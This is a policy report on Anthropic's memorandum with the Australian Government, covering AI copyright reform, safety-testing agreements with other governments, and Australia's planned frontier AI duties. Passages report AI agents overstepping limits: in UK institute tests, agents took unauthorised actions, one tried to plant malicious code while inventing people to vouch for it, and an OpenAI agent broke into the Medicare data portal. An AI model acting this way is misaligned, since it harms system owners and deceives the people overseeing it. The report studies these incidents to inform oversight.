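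Another argument for reform does not depend on trusting AI companies. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told a parliamentary inquiry in September that Australian rights holders had "very limited control and payment" when companies used their work. Most of the copying happens overseas, where existing Australian law does not protect artists. Training in Australia would give the government more control over the conditions. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the government would use that control to get artists a good price.

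Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, tried to find a compromise. Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released in August show that the group sent Charlton's office a proposal in May and arranged to discuss it. Under the proposal, companies would pay a fee for a permit to train in Australia, follow the Expectations, and respect a practical opt-out for creators. A separate fund would support creators. The group kept the fund apart from the permit partly to avoid constitutional problems and partly so that nobody could treat it as a disguised licensing scheme. It called its plan the opposite of a text and data mining exception because companies would have obligations, but copyright owners who did not opt out would still lose the right to be asked before companies trained on their work.

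### The case against

Artists and publishers answer that licensing already works. IT Brief Australia's examples include OpenAI's agreements with The Guardian and News Corp, Google's with AAP, and deals between the major record companies and AI platforms. These show that large copyright owners can reach agreements, but they are weaker evidence that licensing works for the many small ones.

Collective licensing is a better answer to that problem. Copyright Agency (2026), which manages licences for authors, publishers and visual artists, points out that one of its licences can cover works by a great many owners. It was developing such licences for AI. But an ordinary collective licence covers only the owners who have joined, so an AI company would still risk claims from the rest.

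Many creators object to losing control as much as to losing money. Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp in Australia, told the Australian Financial Review (2026) in March that newsrooms were open for business but "not an open buffet for Silicon Valley". In May, 18 media and creative organisations signed a joint statement against reopening the rules. Josephine Johnston of the Copyright Agency warned that a fund would leave creators dependent on the priorities of future governments and the generosity of technology companies, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. The objection is serious because a later government could cut a fund much more easily than it could take away a property right.

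### Pocock's "dirty deal"

In late June, Senator David Pocock said he had learned of a plan to give companies a copyright exemption in return for putting at least 50 billion Australian dollars into data centres and about 350 million a year into a fund for creators. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal", and Lovelace quotes him in the Senate accusing the government of a "secret plan" to sell out Australian creatives.

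The government denied this. But The Australian Financial Review soon reported that Anthropic wanted a similar deal, according to The Next Web's *Australia's AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag*. Anthropic declined to comment on the negotiations. The newspaper's report is evidence that the industry was proposing such a deal, but not that ministers had accepted it.

The report is also hard to reconcile with the Treasury's brief, according to which Anthropic did not want an exemption. The company may have asked for more in June than it had in March. Or the two sides may have used different names for the same thing, since a rule that lets a company train on everything for a fixed payment gives the company "certainty" but looks like an exemption to an author.

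Cabinet was reportedly divided. Ayres and Charlton were the most interested in attracting AI investment, while Rowland and Tony Burke, who is also arts minister, wanted to protect creators. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, thought the government was moving too fast and giving up its bargaining power.

### Albanese's promise to artists

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese said that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". He said that writers, musicians, artists and journalists had to keep ownership and control of their work, including "control of the price and value", and that using their work to train AI without that control was "theft". He promised that Australian law would state this explicitly.

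Creators' groups were pleased. *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (Jenke, 2026) quotes Herd calling the speech a clear message to AI companies to get on with licensing. But Albanese did not mention a text and data mining exception or choose between the licensing schemes. He said that no country had got the balance right, and that he wanted more global companies to develop AI in Australia. He also spoke of artists' "control", which is less precise than "permission" because an artist who can opt out has some control even if nobody asks for permission.

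### The proposals that Pocock tabled

On 15 September, Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms" in the Senate. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under the first, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that was not digitally protected. Under the second, it would make deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also grant access to non-members' work. Under both, creators who wanted to opt out would have to protect their work digitally.

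Later accounts differ. In November, the two options were reportedly a central fund for creators and a minimum number of deals. The government may have changed its proposals or been considering several versions. The table compares the main ideas with the existing law.

| Arrangement | How a creator can keep work out | Who sets the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing (the existing law) | Refuse a licence | The creator and the AI company |
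| Text and data mining exception | Impossible, unless the law adds an opt-out | No payment is required |
| Statutory licence | Usually impossible | The scheme |
| Minimum number of deals | Protect the work digitally | Owners with deals negotiate; others may get nothing |
| Collective licence that includes non-members | Protect the work digitally | Collecting societies and AI companies |
| Central fund | Unclear | Probably the government |

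Only the first arrangement clearly gives each artist the control over price that Albanese had promised two months earlier. A collective licence comes closest among the others, because an organisation representing artists would negotiate for them. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposals a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". This fairly describes how the first option would treat people without a deal, but it is less fair to the second, which would require AI companies to pay for a licence.

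An opt-out also works better for newspapers, which can put their articles behind a paywall, than for musicians, who cannot control every copy of a song on the internet. Authors earn an average of 18,000 Australian dollars a year from their work, according to the Australian Society of Authors, and can rarely afford to search for copies of it. Those who did opt out would get no income from training, according to The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026).

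The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. Its earlier denial concerned the specific deal Pocock described, and the reported contents of the documents do not link either option to a sum of investment. Copyright and investment were still connected, however. Priestley told the September inquiry that attracting investment was part of the policy objective her department had been asked to consider.

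### The cyber chief's call for local training

On 18 September Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told the same inquiry that training frontier models in Australia would bring "significant benefits for national security". She said that the directorate already had access to the most advanced models available, but only through a digital connection with the United States. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports her evidence.

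Bradshaw wanted the resilience of "actually hosting models in Australia". Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI and information officer, did not want to rely on technology overseas, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Hosting a finished model in Australia would address much of this concern without requiring anyone to train a model there or change copyright law. Some risk would remain, because an American company would still have to obey an American order to stop providing its model.

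Other arguments apply to training itself. Cameron Gifford, of the prime minister's department, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained their models in Australia. Wilson hoped the work would bring Australian experts home. Bradshaw suggested the government could require companies to give it early access to new models for testing. But a country could make early testing a condition of selling a model there, wherever the company trained it. Toby Walsh saw "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting an overseas company train its models in Australia. His claim is too strong if training would give the government real influence over a developer, but nobody at the hearing appears to have explained how it would do so.

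The memorandum promised technical exchanges, but more than five months after the signing, Bradshaw said in evidence that her agency was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about abnormal behaviour by AI systems. If the exchanges were working well, the country's main cyber agency should not have had to rely so much on the news, although Anthropic may have told the Safety Institute more.

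### Does the Queensland lease weaken Anthropic's argument?

Anthropic's lease of space in the Western Downs became public on 16 September, the day after Pocock tabled the documents. The company had signed it without any change to copyright law, which suggests that at least some of its investment in Australia did not depend on copyright reform.

Copyright law was evidently not preventing companies from planning to run their models in Australia. Anthropic has now leased a site for inference without any copyright reform, and OpenAI had already agreed in 2025 to become a major customer of an Australian data centre. Anthropic's lease disproves the broadest version of the claim, made in the article attached to the Treasury's brief, that copyright is a hurdle to inference as well as training.

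The narrower claim in the brief still holds, because it was about "model development". Information Age reported that Anthropic was expected to use the campus to run Claude, but not to train it unless the law changed. OpenAI drew the same distinction that week. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until the government dealt with copyright.

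The lease is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its terms are secret, so Anthropic may be able to reduce its commitment or leave, and the council has not approved the campus. Anthropic may also have signed because it expected reform. Training needs large numbers of chips that work together as one system, while inference can be divided among many smaller groups. A campus this large could probably accommodate either, so the lease might be partly a bet that training will become practical there later.

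The lease should still change how the government values a deal. If data centres for running models will come even without copyright reform, the government should exclude their construction jobs and rent from the benefits of reform and count only the additional investment in training and any influence that comes with it.

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Opposition from overseas has grown since September. On 19 October more than 50 organisations, including the News/Media Alliance (2026), wrote to Albanese that the reported proposals were an exception "in all but name". They warned that companies could use Australia to launder copyright infringement from around the world. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) argued on 2 November that the proposals would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States and several copyright treaties. It also objected to a fund for Australian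 creators, because the agreement requires Australia to treat American creators equally. Both groups are interested parties, and nobody can test their arguments properly until the government publishes a draft law.

Rod Sims, who led Australia's competition regulator when the country made Google and Meta pay for news, warned in November that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven". He said AI companies were asking Australia for what they could not get in the United States. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) also reports his warning that foreign copyright owners could bring a constitutional challenge, because the Commonwealth may acquire property only "on just terms". He wanted companies to negotiate, or courts to decide. Sims was probably too confident that American and Australian law have the same effect, since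 American courts have not settled how far fair use covers training.

The government was still considering its two options in mid-November, and no final decision or draft copyright law appears to have been made public by early December. Hamilton Locke expected draft legislation in early 2027. The Productivity Commission, which had first suggested the exception, recommended in its final report that the government monitor the situation for three years and act only if the uncertainty remained.

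## Similar agreements with other governments and how they have held

When Anthropic announced the Australian memorandum, it wrote that the arrangement mirrored those it had with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. This is only partly true, because the American and British institutes had been testing Claude models before release since 2024, and Anthropic does not promise such access in the Australian text.

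### The American, British and Japanese agreements

The American agreements are the oldest. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute said it would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with both companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the two partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with AI companies, but NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

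Britain has two arrangements with Anthropic. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed and published a memorandum on "AI opportunities", which is largely about public services, science and the economy. Separately, the UK institute, AISI, has access to unreleased models through voluntary cooperation that began before the memorandum. Anthropic said that by September 2025 government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions that were not public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's blog also lists a joint study from October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggested that it may be easier than people thought to corrupt a model by planting harmful material in its training data.

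The Australian memorandum follows the British one on opportunities, but the British successes that make such agreements look valuable came from the other arrangement.

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, when it opened its Tokyo office. Anthropic said the memorandum covered evaluation methods, but the text does not appear to be public. Japan was not part of the testing of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to that model for safety testing. Of the three arrangements Anthropic named, Japan's is probably the most similar to Australia's.

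### Singapore and South Australia

Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 14 October 2026, the day it opened its Singapore office. The memorandum covers AI safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). The company promised "technical exchanges", a term also used in clause 2.1 of the Australian memorandum.

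Michael Sellitto, who had handled the Australian talks for Anthropic, took questions that day. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports him saying that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, though any organisation can apply to the company's verification program for cyber defenders. That answer was more useful than anything Anthropic told Australians in April, because it made clear what the agreement leaves out. Sellitto also said Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company.

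OpenAI's August 2026 agreement is with a state government, South Australia's. Australian states run public hospitals and schools and decide many planning applications, so an agreement with one can matter a great deal to a company that wants customers or a building site. But copyright, foreign investment and national intelligence are federal matters, so even a very good state agreement could not replace a federal one on the security risks of frontier models.

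### Comparing the designs

The table covers Anthropic's five agreements. "Not announced" means that an item is not known to be part of the agreement, though a confidential text could include it.

| Government party | Date | Text public? | Access before release | Joint research | Incident reporting | Economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Safety Institute | August 2024, since updated | No | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Not announced |
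| United Kingdom: Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | February 2025 | Yes | Through separate voluntary cooperation | Yes | Not announced | Yes, from the Economic Index |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | October 2025 | Apparently not | Not announced | On evaluation methods | Not announced | Not announced |
| Australia: Department of Industry, Science and Resources | April 2026 | Yes | No | Something to explore | No | Yes, from the Economic Index |
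| Singapore: Ministry of Digital Development and Information | October 2026 | Apparently not | No priority access | Technical exchanges on evaluation | Yes | Not announced |

Access to models before release is the term a safety body should want most. The best reason to leave it out is that a new institute may not be able to use it. That reason fits Australia in April but not Singapore, which has tested AI systems for years and still did not get priority access. Anthropic, or the US Government, may not want to give many countries early access, since each extra recipient is another place from which someone could steal a model.

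Publishing an agreement lets outsiders check what the parties have done, but it also gives both sides a reason to write vaguely. A confidential text can name models, dates and security rules. Governments can get most of the benefits of both by publishing the main agreement and keeping a technical annex secret.

In the United States and Japan, Anthropic's partner is the institute whose staff do the technical work. An agreement with a ministry can cover more subjects, including economic data and AI in public services, but a ministry hoping for a data centre may be reluctant to complain about a missing safety test. Singapore's government has a further reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because more than 1,500 officers of its technology agency use Claude Code.

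Incident reporting is the least demanding useful term because it requires no access to a model. Its value was obvious by October, because the public had learned of the OpenAI agent's June intrusion into the Medicare portal only when Albanese disclosed it in September. Australia's memorandum could have included incident reporting, which was on the agenda for the one-hour safety meeting planned for around the time of the signing.

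### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

Britain had the strongest position of any foreign government. It had put £360 million into its institute, while the American equivalent was due to receive about US$10 million in 2026. In April the British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. In July Anthropic reported the institute's simulated cyber attacks among the tests of Claude Opus 5.

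Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it beforehand, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US Government to expand access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

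The Financial Times broke the story about a week later, reporting concern in the British civil service and at the institute. Jones reports that the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It did not explain the missing test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials feared the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

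The reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK institute until the US Government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, adding that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company would comment, and the White House press office did not reply to reporters.

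On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test the new models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second that Anthropic had withheld from the institute within a month. For OpenAI, the evidence is mainly that the White House made the request, and how the company responded is less clear.

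The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to accept as it stands. In the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability. Unless the US Government had already finished with Astra, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Anthropic's caution may have another explanation. A few weeks before the release, the institute had disclosed that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, with Mythos 5 responsible for 17. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately turned off cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. It could reasonably have delayed handing over a successor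 until the institute had secured its test environment. But no report gives this as the reason, and the institute was still able to test Astra.

The missing test mattered because Anthropic was reporting that the new model behaved better in the company's own simulations. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the company warned that these figures do not predict behaviour in real use. An independent body that had just seen Mythos 5 misbehave did not get the chance to test its successor before launch, although it was well placed to check whether the new model was better.

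On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers can again give the UK institute early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The reversal came 40 days after Anthropic released the model and 17 days after Politico's report.

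Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, while the other reports describe a request. Anthropic could have refused a request, but doing so would have been risky because it was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and in June the government had cut off foreigners' access to two of its models.

The reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to, and the British arrangement remains voluntary. British test results from before a later model's launch would be the best evidence that access is back to normal. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), was an early opportunity for such testing.

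After this, Narayan planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also due to announce changes to a cyber security bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals, report more AI-related breaches. These changes would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 either, because they apply to those operators, and the decision about the model lay in Washington and San Francisco.

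### What Australia could do if access stopped

If Anthropic stopped sharing findings with Australia's Safety Institute, the government would have no right under the memorandum to continued cooperation, or even to an explanation.

Officials would first need to find out who had made the decision. In Britain, the public explanation came 23 days after the model's release, and for much of that time Anthropic appeared to have snubbed the institute. It would help if the Australian memorandum included a sentence requiring each side to give notice and a reason when it withholds something. That sentence could be non-binding, like the rest of the memorandum.

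If the decision were Anthropic's own, Australia would have some influence, because the company wants approval for a data centre, certainty about copyright, and government customers. Ministers cannot lawfully refuse a planning application because a company skipped a safety briefing, but they can decline to appear at its events, say publicly that cooperation has stopped, and sign a better agreement with one of its competitors. These steps would probably work best before the company got what it wanted.

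If the US Government made the decision, pressure on Anthropic would achieve little. The Australian Government would have to lobby the US Government, as Narayan did. Australia is a close ally, but Britain had more to offer, because its institute finds weaknesses that American companies then fix. An Australian request would be more persuasive if the Safety Institute had a speciality, such as testing attacks on mines or remote power grids.

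In the meantime, the institute could test the models on sale. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. The institute could study how Fable 5.1 behaves in ordinary work and how easily people get around the safeguards, but it could not properly measure the hacking and biology skills that those safeguards block.

Australia could also make access a legal condition of selling a model there. This would give the government more power over the company, but a developer facing conflicting orders from the Australian and US governments would almost certainly obey the US government and delay its Australian release.

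### Learning from allies' tests

A small institute can still learn a lot without early access. The British institute publishes many of its findings and has publicly released much of its testing software, including the Inspect framework. Since June 2026, it has also released parts of the computer systems behind its evaluations. Australia's institute has a small budget and would be foolish to rebuild these tools.

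Britain also wants to help. In April Liz Kendall, then its technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

The British institute may be limited in what it can tell Australia's about Claude under their May agreement, because Anthropic gives it confidential information that it may need the company's consent to pass on. Australia could therefore ask Anthropic for written permission for the American and British institutes to share their findings about Claude with Australia's institute. This would burden the company very little and would create no new copy of an unreleased model that could be stolen. For an institute of Australia's size, these findings might be more useful than early access.

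However, an institute that relies on a single ally's test results still depends on the US Government, because the ally depends on it too. When Britain could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, Australia also lost the chance to get British findings about it. For those weeks, the only government test results available would have been American, and only if the US Government chose to share them.

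Tests of freely downloadable models do not have this weakness. The British institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Safety Institute could test such models itself without anybody's permission and learn roughly what attackers can do with tools that no company can take away, though it would still be some months behind on the most capable systems.

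### The case for managed dependence

Merchant makes the United States Studies Centre's case for managed dependence. She argues that trying to become self-sufficient would waste money, so Australia should concentrate on improving the terms on which it uses foreign frontier models. She therefore wants both access terms in the memorandums with companies and an agreement with the US Government.

Her starting point is hard to dispute. Developers spend far more on a frontier model than Australia could justify for independence, and an Australian model would probably be out of date by the time it was ready. Negotiating for access is much cheaper, and Australia has land, energy and a close alliance to bargain with.

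The British episode shows that the agreement between governments is the more important half of this plan. A promise of access from Anthropic would have been little use once the White House asked the company to wait. The administration has also started to decide which organisations may join the companies' restricted programs, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The report relies on CNBC's sources, who disagree with the White House that participation is voluntary.

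Britain had a similar agreement with the United States. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a partnership to test models jointly and share access to them, but it did not prevent the loss of access in September 2026, under a different US president. Between June and October 2026, the US Government banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models, lifted the ban, asked companies to keep new models from Britain, and withdrew the request. After the first of those reversals, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. Australia cannot manage its dependence on these models well if it does not know those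 terms.

Merchant could fairly reply that Britain got its access back within weeks, probably because of its close relationship with Washington. A country without such a relationship might have waited much longer. The objection is therefore a good reason to prepare for agreements with the United States to fail, but not to avoid making them.

The most practical preparation is to keep a downloadable model running on Australian computers for essential work. The leading downloadable models are Chinese, which raises security concerns, so officials would have to test them carefully before connecting them to sensitive networks. An older model would also be a poor defence against attackers who had the newest one. But if the US government cut off access again, an agency with a tested fallback would lose some months of progress instead of possibly having to stop work altogether.

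## Australia's move from voluntary agreements to mandatory rules

On the day he signed the memorandum, Amodei stressed the importance of regulating AI, while the government was still relying mainly on existing laws. "I'm the last person to deny that there are all these risks," he said at Parliament House, as Wong and Shteyman reported. The same day, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated the National AI Plan's position on existing laws almost word for word. Chalmers told reporters that investment in data centres had to come with obligations, but the government then had only its non-binding Expectations.

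The government had already changed its position on mandatory rules once. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and then minister Ed Husic said Australians wanted stronger protections. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended against such guardrails because they might discourage innovation. The National AI Plan then dropped them. *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, by the legal scholars Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker, called this "a major reversal". The government reversed its position again three and a half months after signing the memorandum.

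### The July speech and the Office of AI

In his speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which the government plans to put into law in early 2027. The standards would require owners of large data centres to financially back new electricity generation for their sites, pay the cost of connecting the sites to the grid, cut their electricity use when the grid is short of power, and use water efficiently. According to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, the standards will incorporate the Expectations, so much of what Anthropic promised to "align" with in clause 3.3 would become law.

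Albanese acknowledged gaps and risks in the existing, fragmented approach (ABC News, *Australia*, 2026). He also warned against handing control of Australia's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies" (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). But he was still trying to attract foreign AI companies, and promised them faster approvals and a single set of rules.

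Frontier model safety was only a small part of the plan at this stage. The government's description of the standards in its release mentions safety once, in a list of requirements that companies would have to show they met. Ayres said in an interview that month that the government would be "legislating standards for large data centres" and establishing the basis for investment in training.

Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), on the day of the speech. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, its tasks are to coordinate the design of the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The same officials are therefore writing conditions for AI companies and trying to attract them. This could help them write workable rules, but it gives them a reason to be lenient with a company that threatens to invest elsewhere.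 The industry department, which signed the memorandum, works with the Office but no longer coordinates the policy.

On 26 August, state and territory leaders endorsed nationally consistent standards at National Cabinet, their forum with the prime minister. The Commonwealth confirmed at the meeting that its law would include conditions "associated with delivering AI training". The law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *Nine governments, one rulebook* that it was unclear what this meant.

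### The September consultation

PM&C answered three weeks later with *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on large data centres and AI training. The public could respond from 18 September to 9 October.

The data centre rules would apply to sites of 30 megawatts or more. Operators would have to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset their total demand, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). They could back up that generation with batteries, pumped hydro or natural gas, and over time they would have to become net producers of clean energy. This is stricter than the Expectations, under which a developer could arguably buy only batteries.

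Companies that train advanced models in Australia would also have to meet safety and security baselines and tell the government about "reportable AI incidents". The journalist cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, was "pleasantly surprised" that the paper included safety arrangements for frontier models, because experts had been asking for them. PM&C did not advertise the safety arrangements much. Its notice inviting submissions, *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), lists energy, water, communities, infrastructure, skills and thresholds as topics, but not safety.

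These safety conditions covered only training in Australia, where no frontier developer was known to be training a model. A company that trained its models in California and sold them to Australians would have had no new safety duties.

### The Medicare portal incident

An AI agent from California had already broken into an Australian government system before the consultation opened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November.

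OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. (Albanese gave the date as 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.) The agent retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

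OpenAI said the agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company said it had not authorised the agent's actions, and it found no evidence that the agent had accessed medical records. Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had obtained personal information, though an investigation continued. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public. The direct harm was therefore probably small, and the slow reporting was a bigger concern.

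It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute:

- OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- It took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
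- The government took nine days to pass the news on. Services Australia first noticed the email the following afternoon, and on 15 September it confirmed the flaw and informed the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre.

A legal duty to report an incident within, say, three days of discovering it would have removed most of the second delay. It would not have helped with the first, which depends on how closely a company watches its own experiments. The third was the government's fault, and it could have avoided most of it without legislation by giving developers a named contact and telling that person whom to alert. This arrangement is one of the things missing from the published memorandum with Anthropic.

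PM&C opened its consultation on incident reporting on 18 September, a day before the prime minister's office apparently learned of the breach. Accounts of the new rules often give the breach too much credit. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, for example, describes the November plans as the government's response to it. The breach probably did persuade ministers to extend the proposed duties from companies that train AI in Australia to those that operate there. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions wider unease after several hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

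### The duties announced in November

On 10 November, Albanese announced that all frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to meet safety and security standards, and that a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six duties:

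1. Keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and deployment. If this covers experimental models, it would apply to the kind of agent that got into the Medicare portal.
2. Take responsibility for managing serious risks from the model. The government has not yet said which risks count as serious or how much risk is acceptable.
3. Allow independent evaluation of models. It is undecided whether this must happen before release, and whether evaluators would get a version with reduced safeguards.
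4. Notify the government quickly of incidents. The law will need a deadline and a definition, since a very broad definition could bury officials in trivial reports.
5. Publish a safety and security framework, meaning the company's own account of how it manages these risks.
6. Keep up with the standards as the government updates them for new technology.

The government aims to introduce the bill in early 2027 but has not set an exact date, the size of the penalties, or a precise threshold for who is covered. It has promised more consultation and has published no estimate of what compliance would cost. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, but it could miss capable models trained efficiently. The regulator may also struggle to enforce the duties against a foreign developer with no Australian office, particularly if anyone can download its models.

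Companies that only use frontier models would remain under existing consumer, privacy and workplace laws, according to Mills.

The government released the results of its rapid review of the Medicare incident on the same day and accepted all 18 recommendations. Many of them ask agencies only to consider a measure, so accepting them does not commit the government to adopting it. Recommendation 3, for example, is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to examine a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it made no reasonable effort to keep its models from doing harm. This offence is not one of the six duties. The review also recommended making fewer government systems reachable from the internet, which would help even if a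 developer broke the rules.

In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) warns that a series of narrow measures, each with its own timetable, may never feel urgent to the organisations that must follow them. The next measure starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A bank that used Claude to help assess loan applications would have to disclose that it used such a program. Anthropic's own duties as a frontier developer would come later. Ministers have also released a draft bill for a digital duty of care, which the Attorney-General's Department says would put the onus on AI companies to design their products safely.

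### What would happen to the memorandum's promises

The planned rules overlap with the memorandum mainly on safety and data centres. The table shows what would change for Anthropic if Parliament passed them as announced.

| Promise | Closest planned rule | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchanges with the Safety Institute (clause 2.1) | None announced | Stays voluntary |
| Sharing findings on capabilities and risks (Anthropic's notice) | Published safety framework; incident reports | Partly a duty; other unpublished findings stay voluntary |
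| Joint safety evaluations (Anthropic's notice) | Independent evaluation | Allowing a test becomes a duty; helping to design one may not |
| Following the Expectations (clause 3.3) | Data centre standards for sites of 30 megawatts or more | Largely becomes law, though perhaps for the site's operator and not its tenant |
| Engagement on energy planning (clause 3.2) | New power supply, connection costs and reduced use at busy times | Replaced in practice by firmer duties |
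| Forecasts of infrastructure needs (clause 4.1) | None announced | Stays voluntary |
| Economic Index research and data (clause 3.1 and the notice) | None announced | Stays voluntary |
| API credits for research institutions (the notice) | Investment in local research, as a condition of training in Australia | Stays voluntary unless Anthropic trains there |
| Skills development (clause 5.2) | Skills and training requirements for large data centres | Partly a duty, probably limited to jobs connected with data centres |
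| Help for the public service; democratic values (clause 5.3) | None announced | Stays voluntary |

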